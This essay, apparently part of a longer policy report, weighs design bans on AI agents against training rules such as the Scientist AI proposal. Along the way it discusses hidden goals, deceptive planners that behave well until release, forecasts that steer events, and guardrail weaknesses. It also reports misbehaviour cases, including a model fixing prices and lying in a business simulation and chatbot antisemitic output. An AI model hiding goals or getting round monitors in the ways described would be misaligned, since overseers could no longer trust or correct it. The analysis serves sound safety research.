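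If Belrose and Pope are right, the forecasting tool almost certainly has no concealed plan, but an autonomous agent trained by similar methods probably wouldn't have one either. A ban on agents would then need some other justification, such as misuse or accidents. In Hubinger's view, the risk depends on which algorithm the model learned in training, and taking away its tools afterwards does not change that algorithm. He also thinks deceptive alignment is unlikely in models trained only to predict, and he worries more about the training that follows.

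### Habits instead of a single aim

Belrose and Pope also criticise how some accounts of scheming describe goals. These accounts treat a model as if it had an all-purpose engine for achieving goals and a separate slot containing the goal, so that changing the contents of the slot would redirect the engine. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to build this, because an all-purpose engine has to retain information that might serve any possible goal, while a specialised network can discard whatever its usual tasks don't need. They expect a model to learn many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. People may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal if that summarises it well.

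Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit internal objective might not govern a system's behaviour. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest score. Even with a very large number of plans to choose from, they expect it to pick something silly, such as a plan in which staff constantly clean the operating room and never operate, rather than a scheme to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. The scorer learned from past plans and lawsuits, so the plans with the most extreme scores would reflect its quirks. The hospital would still have a serious problem, but the system would not be cleverly working to avoid lawsuits.

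Carlsmith allows that a model's goals might consist of "a tangled kludge of local heuristics, patterns of attention, impulses, and so on". In that case, he thinks, training could keep changing those goals even while the model tried to protect them. But he points out that people have habits and impulses and still act on explicit aims. Someone who buys a flight to New York, for example, usually does so because she wants to go there. Belrose and Pope don't deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. Habits could therefore describe one model well but a more capable one poorly.

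The forecasting tool could quite easily develop a damaging tendency to round small risks down, because training would barely discourage it. If an event has true probability *q*, a forecast of *p* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected Brier score, where higher scores are worse. Reporting 10 per cent when the truth is 40 per cent adds 0.09. Reporting 0.1 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent adds only 0.000081, about a thousandth as much. But if the ministry asked about the risk of generator failure at each of 500 hospitals, and the true risk at each was 1 per cent, it should expect five failures, while forecasts of 0.1 per cent would imply fewer than one.

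A change in training might correct this, but no rule about tools, memory or autonomy would. Under a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the penalty for the smaller error would be about a twentieth of the penalty for the larger one, so training would discourage the habit much more strongly. Checking enough forecasts against events would also reveal the habit.

The habits view provides one good argument for design limits. Belrose and Pope leave open how a model's habits would combine when software runs it as a long-term agent. If scattered habits become the sustained pursuit of an outcome only when a program calls the model repeatedly and stores its plans, banning such programs would keep the habits from combining in this way. One comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* describes systems like the Go program AlphaGo as learned heuristics guiding a built-in search that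 directly maximises reward. The commenter expects AI to develop in this direction and thinks most of the danger lies there. However, a ban on programs that call a model repeatedly would not limit search that the model carries out within a single answer.

### Characters instead of a single aim

A language model can also produce behaviour that looks goal-directed by writing a character who has goals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what David wants, but it does not follow that the network has any ambition of its own.

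On this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people and characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example changes how the model represents the Assistant's character. This would explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names can also answer that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century speaker might. It would also explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as secretly writing insecure code, leads to broad harmful behaviour. Someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious in other ways.

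In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training would have encouraged that goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model probably generated a plausible secret for an AI character rather than revealing a real one.

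*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to four character traits. In the open model OLMo-3, these directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Later training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits, but the directions remained largely effective for steering it. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters learned during pretraining, though it does not show that every aim in a model belongs to a character.

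Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. The network might resemble a simulation engine, which runs the Assistant without having aims of its own. Or it might have its own aims and use the Assistant as a mask, in which case the objection about hidden goals would apply in full. They also warn that current methods may detect characters carried over from pretraining more easily than anything learned later, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

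If the account is right, the important question about the forecasting tool is which character its answers come from. Its developers presumably want a careful forecaster, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may value things nobody intended. If the tool has picked up some of the manner of an official who dislikes causing alarm, it might understate the risk of epidemics, floods and bank failures. The same paper defines a persona by values that stay consistent across situations, so a persona could slant many separate answers in one direction without any memory linking them, which earlier seemed to require a hidden goal.

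Testing might miss such a character. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the instructions that request a persona from the situation in which the model expresses it, and notes that a persona that scores low under the default instructions may score high when the instructions ask for it. If a customer asked the tool to answer as the minister's spokesman, it might give different numbers from those the developers tested. A design rule could set the tool's standing instructions, but the customer would still write the questions.

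### What a ban can do about habits and characters

Design limits would prevent some of the harm that a bad character could do. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise a business's profits while running it, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A product that could not act for a business could not carry out such a scheme itself. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* recounts that xAI's Grok chatbot briefly identified at times as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. This happened through conversation alone, so a ban on tools and autonomous loops would have permitted the product. A rule allowing only probabilities as output would have stopped the comments, but the probabilities could still have been slanted.

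The objection to design bans therefore does not depend on hidden goals. A ban also leaves harmful habits and characters in place, and the permitted outputs may be enough to express them. This version of the objection is weaker in one respect, because such slants are easier to detect. A model with a hidden goal might answer accurately whenever it expected a check, but a habit would not disappear for that reason, and neither would a character unless it was deceitful. Comparing the tool's past forecasts with what happened would therefore expose most slants of this kind. It would not expose a slant in a forecast about 2050, which cannot be checked yet, or in a forecast of an outbreak that the ministry then acted to prevent.

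## The proposal to restrict training instead of the product

Some researchers accept that training can give a model aims nobody chose, and conclude that the restriction should apply to training. The fullest version of this position is Scientist AI, the non-agentic design by Bengio and colleagues. Its central component, the Predictor, would learn from specially labelled data and never receive a reward for the effects of its answers. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare this ideal to the laws of physics, which describe a falling apple the same way no matter who is lying underneath. They work at LawZero, the organisation developing the system.

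The proposal also limits the finished product. The Predictor has no memory between questions, returns only probabilities and sits behind a filter. But Bengio and colleagues rely on the training rules to stop the Predictor from acquiring aims.

### Three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence the three pillars of agency. Intelligence here covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it, and a system counts as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. For example, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) has no preference if training rewards it only for accurate probabilities, but it does if its developers give one category twice the weight of another.

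The forecasting tool could acquire a preference in this way. Suppose its developers worry about missed outbreaks and double the Brier penalty whenever the event happens. If the evidence supports a probability *q* and the tool reports *p*, the expected penalty is 2*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 2*q*/(1 + *q*). When the evidence supports 40 per cent, the best-scoring forecast is therefore 57 per cent. The caution may be sensible, but the ministry cannot tell from the number that it has been added. Under the Scientist AI plan, the forecast would stay at 40 per cent and a separate, visible rule would determine how cautious to be.

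The plan leaves intelligence unrestricted because the system's uses depend on it. Bengio and colleagues want the system to speed up research and check the actions of other AI systems, and they think a checker must be at least as capable as the system it checks. The plan limits both of the other pillars because people would act on the system's estimates even if it could do nothing but produce them.

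### How agency could emerge despite the design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that if training rewarded long-term accuracy, one good strategy would be to make the world more predictable. A forecast can also change the event it describes, an effect researchers call performative prediction.

Suppose a regulator publishes the tool's forecast of a run on a bank. If the forecast is 30 per cent, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 30 per cent. If it is 95 per cent, frightened depositors withdraw their money and the chance is 95 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the second has a better expected Brier score (about 0.05, compared with 0.21 for the first). A training process that scored published forecasts would therefore favour a tool whose forecasts caused bank runs.

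The plan has several safeguards against this. Training uses a fixed dataset and receives no feedback from the world. Users can ask how likely a run is, assuming nobody reads the answer. The system starts afresh with each question. A hidden agent might still infer its situation from the wording, so the paper suggests not mentioning the AI in the question where possible. The system should also refuse questions with impossible premises. A conditional probability is the probability that the premise and the outcome both occur, divided by the probability of the premise. A premise with probability zero therefore gives zero divided by zero, and a hidden aim could influence the answer without making it less accurate.

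Another argument is that the system gives shorter theories a higher prior probability. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so ten bits of instructions for pursuing a hidden goal would divide it by 1,024. Planning towards that goal would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. However, the length penalty applies to the theories that the system uses to explain its data, and an unwanted goal could instead form in the neural network that estimates the probabilities. The paper calls for more research on this threat.

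### Separating claims from facts

Developers would rewrite the training data before the model learns from it, a step called contextualization, to keep the model from picking up the purposes of the people who wrote the text. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a particular source made that claim on a particular date, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements appear as plain facts. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat them, while a model trained on contextualized data would mainly learn about the people making them.

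Labels alone would teach the model only who said what. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a component called the Explainer, which proposes causes for each record. When the record is a claim, the causes must include the possibility that the claim is true, and the Predictor assigns this a probability. If inspectors, drivers and a newspaper all report cracks in a bridge, real cracks would explain all three reports. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to favor such shared explanations because they account for more of the data with fewer assumptions. They present this expectation as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases of a question.

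Contextualization addresses two problems from earlier sections. The first is that a forecaster might learn to report what commentators expect instead of what the evidence supports. Contextualized data presents an expert's forecast as a record of what the expert said, which distinguishes it from an answer to the ministry's question about the hospitals themselves. The second is that the model might answer as a character, such as an official who dislikes causing alarm, and contextualization gives it less reason to do so. But labels cannot supply missing evidence, so if commentators had been right about every outbreak in the data, the model would need other information, such as how diseases spread, to know when to disagree with them.

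Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but provide no completed algorithm. The algorithm would have to sort an enormous body of text into claims and facts with few errors. They also rule out starting the Predictor from an existing language model, although they think experiments with one could provide useful evidence. But the short-term plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is to fine-tune an existing model to check other systems. An early product of the programme could therefore lack the protection that training from scratch is supposed to provide.

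### Removing rewards for consequences

A training process is consequence-invariant if it never rewards or selects a model for the effects that its deployed outputs have, or that developers expect them to have. The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers.

The rule covers more than reinforcement learning. Suppose a company gives five versions of the forecasting tool to different ministries for a year, then keeps the most accurate one. No version received a reward, but a version whose forecasts made events easier to predict would have had an advantage, so the company has selected partly for effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule out this kind of selection. Developers may still add what they observe after release to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

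For the forecasting tool, the rule would forbid training on human ratings, which reward an answer for its effect on the rater. It would probably allow developers to score practice forecasts against events the forecasts could not have influenced, as Turtel and colleagues did with their forecaster. A forecaster that learns to search the web is a harder case. Bengio and colleagues would let a trained component choose searches if success meant a more accurate estimate. Their safety argument would not cover training the Predictor itself through live interaction and feedback on the results.

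They also give a formal definition, based on whether training would treat Predictors the same way if someone swapped futures that were equally likely beforehand. In their example, a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn, and the published forecast influences the odds. Because left and right are mirror images, a Predictor with the same invariance cannot steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, as it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the counter towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

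The formal property may not cover this example, because it prevents arbitrary preferences only between equivalent futures, and an overwhelmed hospital and a quiet one are not obviously equivalent in this sense. Bengio and colleagues call the dependence on available symmetries "a critical caveat" but do not analyse it. They also say the property is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. A regulator enforcing the rule would therefore need to see the training objective, how the model was updated and how developers chose the final version.

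A company that followed the rule perfectly could still produce a mesa-optimizer by accident. The rest of the safety argument is meant to show that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely to result.

### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer, a filter called the guardrail compares the Predictor's estimates of the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the harm happens to the probability that it does not.

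Suppose the system withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than 0.5, and releasing a particular answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 3 per cent. The log-odds would rise by about 1.12, so with an accurate Predictor the system would withhold the answer. If the Predictor instead put the second probability at 1.2 per cent, the calculated rise would be only 0.18, and the system would release the answer. One such error might be accidental, but the Predictor would have to make errors like this repeatedly to bring about a harm that depended on many answers.

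The same model supplies both the Predictor's answers and the guardrail's estimates of harm, so the guardrail is not an independent check. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using another instance of Scientist AI as a check, but a copy of the same model would share its faults. The guardrail also relies on withholding an answer being the safe choice, which may be wrong when a ministry needs a forecast during an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

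### The safety bound

Training is partly random. Different starting parameters, or a different order of examples, can lead to a different Predictor. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely the process is to produce a dangerous one, meaning a Predictor that, even behind its guardrail, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. They measure this harm using the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that ideal reasoning would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. Their central result is:

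Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The definitions of the two terms sort Predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones overall.

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are still random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

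The bound holds because no band starts with a dangerous share above R_shell, and training can multiply that share by at most C_bad. No band can therefore end with a dangerous share above R_shell × C_bad. Every trained Predictor belongs to some band, so the overall probability of a dangerous one is an average of the bands' shares and cannot exceed that product either.

The numbers in this table are invented:

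| R_shell | C_bad | Highest possible probability of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a billion | 100 million | One in ten |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | One, so the bound rules nothing out |

Bengio and colleagues say that neither term can be computed directly in practice, so how reassuring the theorem is depends on the strength of the arguments that both terms are small.

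### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The Predictor checking the chatbot would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

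This calculation is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But the example does, and that is almost entirely why dangerous Predictors are so rare in it. A Predictor with a general tendency to understate psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one Predictor in 100 had a strong enough tendency, one in 100 would be dangerous. The habits and characters described in the previous section could have this effect.

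Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by requiring the training objective to give real weight to questions about harm, so a Predictor that often understated harm would have a higher loss and probably fall into a different band. But R_shell is the worst share in any band, so moving these Predictors to another band does not necessarily reduce it. A more detailed bound in the paper's appendix deals with this by weighting each band by the chance that training leads there. They also warn there that the argument can fail if harmful errors coincide with changes to the model that barely affect its loss. This could happen if a Predictor habitually rounded small risks down, which a Brier score barely penalises.

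Fornasiere and colleagues observe that a randomly initialised network is very unlikely to have a coherent goal, which is plausible because it can barely do anything. However, the bound also requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among random networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one. Such networks are so uncommon that researchers could not find enough of them by random sampling to check this.

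Evidence against a small R_shell would be easier to obtain. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that such Predictors are rare, although a search that found none would not prove it.

### Mesa-optimization as a dispute about C_bad

The theorem covers dangerous answers whatever their cause, including ordinary errors and mesa-optimizers (also called inner optimizers). One can infer from the bound that much of the dispute about mesa-optimization is about C_bad, and specifically about whether training favours goal-directed solutions by accident, even though nothing rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world.

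Suppose that one in a billion Predictors at some level of loss is dangerous, but that one in 10,000 is dangerous among those that contain a general-purpose planner. Training might nearly always produce planners, because planning helps a model predict people. The dangerous share would then rise by a factor of 100,000, to one in 10,000, even though training rewarded planners for their accuracy and never for harm.

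Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect mesa-optimizers, such as varied tasks and a preference for simple solutions. These reasons suggest that this factor could be large but don't show that it is, because a planner can be harmless. Part of the worry also concerns R_shell, because if nearly every accurate network contained a planner, no matter how developers found the network, more of these networks might be dangerous even before training favoured any of them.

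Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. C_bad could be large only if the information used in training happened to point towards them by accident. The researchers expect this accidental effect to depend on the relatively few errors needed for a particular harm. They expect the rarity of dangerous Predictors to grow with the enormous number of questions a Predictor can answer, and therefore to outweigh the accidental effect.

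They propose taking models with similar loss and testing whether training quantities, such as gradients (which indicate how to change the parameters to reduce the loss), predict which models are dangerous, as measured by some substitute for real harm. If the predictions were good, C_bad could be large. This test would be more informative than further argument about simplicity, though its value would depend on how well the substitute represented the harms that matter.

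Belrose and Pope object to the counting argument for scheming because counting networks is little help in predicting which ones training will find. The same objection applies to arguing for safety on the grounds that few Predictors are dangerous. The bound allows for this objection by including C_bad, but does not give it a value. Belrose and Pope think scheming is very unlikely to emerge, which would suggest a small C_bad for deceptive Predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even training for pure prediction would probably lead to steering eventually, which suggests that one of the bound's two terms is large.

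Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. They argue that with enough computation, the Predictor's answers approach the ideal ones, and the system becomes as safe as an ideal Predictor behind the same guardrail. This argument does not depend on C_bad, but it still assumes that the ideal system is safe enough, even though many individually acceptable answers could add up to serious harm. Any real training run also stops before reaching the ideal, so the fallback gives no assurance about a particular product.

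### Hidden knowledge and agents built on top

A model might encode information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of getting the model to output this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI addresses part of this problem by having the Explainer generate reasons in ordinary language and the Predictor assign each one a probability. A false reason that fits badly with the others should then increase the loss.

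Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not solve the problem, because a network may contain information that cannot be expressed in words. They also accept that an inner optimizer could exist in the Predictor's weights, producing coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that it would have to show up in the explanations or maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which is improbable according to the bound. The defence against a well-hidden optimizer therefore depends again on C_bad and R_shell being small.

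The guarantee also does not cover agents that developers build using the Predictor. This is a serious gap because customers want systems that search, run code and carry out tasks, and a company offering only probabilities might lose to competitors. Bengio and colleagues suggest putting any agency in ordinary program code that people can inspect, with the Predictor estimating the risk of each action. The goals would then be easier to find than in a network's weights. But the paper does not show that such an agent, or a group of interacting Predictors, would be safe.

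Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict a public version of the Predictor to factual questions and bar questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. This would also hinder customers who tried to build an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next. However, this restriction is a rule about the product and works only while the operator enforces it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls for security measures and regulation to stop people from deliberately turning the system into an agent. Even if the training rules worked perfectly, governments would still need rules about who could use the Predictor and what software they could connect to it.

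The proposal is still mostly a plan. Bengio and colleagues present mathematical and informal arguments but no results from a trained Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component as it develops. One way to keep a forecast's effects out of the training signal is to get accurate answers to counterfactual questions during training, but they say this remains an open problem.

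## Does training for prediction alone produce goals?

The safety bound for Scientist AI is reassuring only if training without rewards for consequences rarely produces a model that pursues outcomes. Pretraining is close to this kind of training because the model learns from a fixed body of text that its outputs cannot change. The parties disagree about whether a model trained only in this way could come to pursue outcomes. If so, a rule against rewarding models for their effects would not be enough. Otherwise, the danger comes from later stages of training, and a regulator would need to know which of those stages a product had been through.

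### Predicting goals, imitating them and having them

Goals can be involved in prediction in several ways that people often confuse. A predictor may represent a person's goals to predict what that person will do. It may write what someone with certain goals would write. Or it may have its own goal about the world that affects its outputs.

To forecast whether a minister will close schools, the tool has to represent what the minister wants, and may work out a plan from the minister's point of view. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that this is not dangerous in itself. They imagine a component that works out which keystrokes would send emails and use a bank account to get some computers manufactured. Working out the keystrokes does not send the emails, and a predictor uses such a plan only as information about what somebody is likely to do.

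Imitation can be dangerous even when the model has no goal of its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of what the process that collected its training text would record. Given a prompt, the model predicts what comes next. If the likeliest author is a dangerous AI, an accurate predictor will write what that AI would write. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a program by 2022. Similarly, asking for research that people are unlikely to produce could lead a model to predict an AI author. One GPT-3.5 model, continuing an article about the future of AI, ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer".

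*Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues that a model that merely imitates has no reason to hide a dangerous plan from researchers who examine its internal activity, while a model with its own goal might. The essay also argues that a perfectly calibrated predictor has no room for further goals, since pursuing one would bias some of its predictions. This is true of an ideal predictor, but it does not show how close real training comes to producing one. The argument also excludes questions with more than one accurate answer, such as those where a forecast makes itself come true.

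### Why a good predictor might plan

Lauro Langosco, first author of the CoinRun study, argues in his working notes *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* that training for prediction could give a model goals of its own. He uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that pursues its objective like a maximiser of expected utility and considers every route to it, including manipulating people or hacking its own hardware.

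The notes describe a series of designs for a safe predictor, each meant to fix a flaw in the previous one. A system scored on predicting a camera's images could get a perfect score by seizing the camera and making it show a blank image forever. Its designers could instead ask it to predict what the camera would have shown if it had given no answer, but the system might still interfere by other means. The next fix, which resembles ordinary practice, is to train the system on a fixed dataset and never act on its outputs during training, so that manipulation never improves the score.

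Langosco doubts that this is enough for a very capable predictor, because training on hard prediction problems favors general methods. Long before such a system could influence anything, it would be deciding which inputs to attend to, which computations to run and when to stop and answer. Training would have shaped those decisions to make its predictions more accurate. If the system later became able to gain computing power by hacking, he thinks it would naturally do so for the same purpose.

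Training might not reveal that a predictor had become a planner. A planner too weak to influence the world would predict as well as it could. One strong enough to understand its situation could do the same until it was released. In both cases, the planner's outputs would match those of a harmless predictor.

Langosco calls this a default assumption and accepts that a general predictor need not be a consequentialist. The weakest step in the argument is from managing computation to acting on the world. A chess program also selects which lines of play to examine, and improving that selection does not lead it to acquire more hardware. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program has no information about hardware, while a general forecaster would have a lot. Whether that information would affect the forecaster's behavior depends partly on what training rewards.

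### Fixed data and data that forecasts change

Developers can score a forecaster on events that its forecasts never touched, or on events that its published forecasts helped to cause. Suppose that a city has a 10 per cent chance of a petrol shortage if the tool forecasts zero. Every 10 points added to the published forecast cause enough panic buying to raise the chance by 8 points. These invented numbers give the following scores:

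| Published forecast | Chance of a shortage | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

In records from before anyone published forecasts, shortages occurred in 10 per cent of comparable weeks. Training on those records favours a forecast of 10 per cent, which becomes too low once the tool publishes it. If developers repeatedly retrain the tool on the new outcomes, its forecast rises from 10 to 18 to 24 per cent and gradually approaches 50 per cent, where it would be accurate. Shortages become far more common without any planning by the tool.

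Training that accounted for the forecast's own influence would have a different result. The accurate forecast of 50 per cent has the worst score in the table, because an event with even odds is the hardest to predict. Forecasts of zero and 100 per cent score best because they make the outcome more predictable, even though both are wrong by 10 points.

The two kinds of training can push a forecast in opposite directions. If the tool publishes a probability *p*, the chance of a shortage is *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, and the expected Brier score is *q* − 2*pq* + *p*². At a forecast of 60 per cent, the chance is 58 per cent. Training on fixed data holds *q* constant, so the slope of the score is 2(*p* − *q*) = 0.04, and lowering the forecast improves the score. If *q* changes with *p*, the score becomes 0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*², with a slope of −0.12 at the same forecast, so raising the forecast improves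 it.

Pretraining uses historical text, which a model's predictions cannot change, so it gives the model no incentive to steer events. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that it gives the model no incentive to ignore its own influence either. The data contain no case in which the model's prediction affected an event, and none in which an effect should have followed but did not. How the model treats its influence after release therefore depends on how it generalises. If a firm planned to trade on the model's forecast of a share price, the model might predict a fall that came true because the forecast caused a sell-off. It would have learned to consider such effects from human writers, who sometimes do so when making their own predictions.

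One remedy would be a predictor that never takes its own influence into account. Hubinger and colleagues call this property "consequence-blindness" and are unsure how to train for it. The term comes from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, which discusses how systems that only answer questions can still manipulate the world. Consequence-blindness is a property of the predictor itself, unlike consequence-invariance, which is a property of the training process.

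Another remedy is to ask about a world where people had agreed to ignore the answer if a random number generator gave a particular result, and the generator gave that result. But other AI systems might still anticipate the answer and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users would probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI at all. Answers about such worlds would be of limited use to a ministry that needs a forecast for the real one.

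### Whether training would correct a planner

A commenter on Langosco's notes argues that training on fixed data would remove a dangerous planner. Suppose part of the tool distorts a forecast now to make later questions easier. Because the data is fixed, the distortion can't change those questions. It only makes the forecast less accurate, so training weakens whatever caused it. If the score depended on the tool's influence, easier questions later could make up for the error.

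Langosco replies that a capable planner would wait until after training to distort anything. The commenter answers that training would first have to produce less capable planners. A planner that can't reliably tell training from release will sometimes mistake one for the other and distort a forecast during training, and training will then weaken the planner. The commenter also thinks that learning not to plan this way is easier than learning both to plan and to hide it.

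A model that performs well in training could also do almost anything afterwards. One that predicted well in training and then crashed, or displayed a picture of a paperclip, would get the same training score as a planner that predicted equally well. Langosco's argument therefore needs a reason to expect a planner in particular.

How strongly training corrects a planner depends on how often the planner makes mistakes. If the tool reported 10 per cent instead of the 40 that the evidence supported, but only on one question in 1,000, its average Brier score would worsen by just 0.00009. Individual outcomes are also noisy, because the distorted forecast scores better than the honest one whenever the event does not happen, which is 60 per cent of the time. A small average penalty still matters over a long training run, so the commenter's argument is good evidence against planners that often make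 mistakes, but much weaker evidence against one that hardly ever acts during training.

Cohen and Hutter give a reason to think that even a cautious planner would not last. Some other part of the network would have to work out the correct answer, and the planner's only useful job during training would be to pass that answer on, which they say a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler or use its parameters to improve accuracy. They acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive.

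*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds reasons why deception should be less likely in predictors than in many other systems. The simplicity argument for deceptive alignment assumes that the intended goal is complicated, as "satisfy human preferences" is, but "predict the next word" is simple for a model that already understands the world. Pretraining also gives a model little reward for understanding its own situation and no direct reward for planning beyond the current prediction.

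The same paper describes a possible exception. A predictor must learn how its data were collected, and what it learns must generalize to unfamiliar cases. An aim such as gaining power could be a compact substitute for this knowledge, because a model with that aim could work out the details when needed. Hubinger and colleagues still consider pretraining relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents.

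### A subagent that models only its own computation

Cohen and Hutter also address the step from managing computation to acting on the world, in response to a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky that resembles Langosco's. Both arguments involve what Cohen and Hutter call a subagent, a part of the network that directs the network's attention. If the subagent chooses among computations to make the prediction accurate, it can choose well only with a model of what its choices do.

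The subagent could model only the computation, up to the point where the answer appears, or it could model each choice as a change to a computer on Earth, with possible effects on people and other machines. Both models fit everything the subagent has experienced, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect outside until it finishes. The narrow model is much simpler, so Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to use it. A subagent that does not model its choices as affecting the planet has no reason to try to control it.

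A critic could reply that a forecaster already needs a detailed model of Earth, including its computers, so the wider model adds no complexity. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model of Earth includes only what the subagent actually does. To compare options, the subagent must also know what would happen if it did something else. It would need an extra rule for changing the state of one particular computer to match each option. That rule adds complexity without making the prediction more accurate.

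The argument is fairly persuasive for a model trained only on fixed text. Such a model may well learn that it is a program on a server, since this would help it predict machine-learning papers and the behaviour of AI companies. But it could know this without choosing computations for their effects on the server.

Even so, the conclusion depends on a judgement about what is simple for a neural network. The narrow model is shorter to write down, but networks reuse what they have already learned. If a network has a general method for working out what would happen if a person or company acted differently, it might need little extra learning to apply that method to its own choices. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a similar concern, that a model managing its own computing resources might come to treat the rest of the world as one of them. Its behaviour would probably not show whether this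 had happened.

Cohen and Hutter also require that the subagent's choices had no visible outside effects during training. A forecaster that works only from supplied text meets this condition. The forecaster that Afifi and colleagues trained to search the web meets it less clearly, because its choices sent requests to other machines and determined what it read next, though the subagent might still treat the web as a large reference book. Training a model to negotiate with people or run a business would violate the condition completely.

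Another argument for the safety of AIs trained to imitate humans is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did would be a very poor imitation. Forecasters are trained for accuracy, not resemblance to people, so their developers cannot rely on this argument.

### Evidence from trained models

Early experiments settled one part of the dispute by showing that networks could learn an optimisation procedure of their own. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues studied small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each prompt contained examples from a simple regression problem, in which the model has to find the rule linking two sets of numbers. The researchers showed that a simplified attention layer could carry out one step of gradient descent on the problem while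 processing the prompt, and that small transformers trained on such problems behaved in almost the same way.

This is close to mesa-optimization as "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines it, since the network improves a solution by an internal standard. But that standard is only how well a rule fits the examples in the prompt. The experiment shows that training for prediction can produce optimisation inside a model, but not that the optimisation would be directed at anything in the world, or that large language models produce most of their answers this way.

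More recently, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied what base models learn from text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

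The researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
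|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

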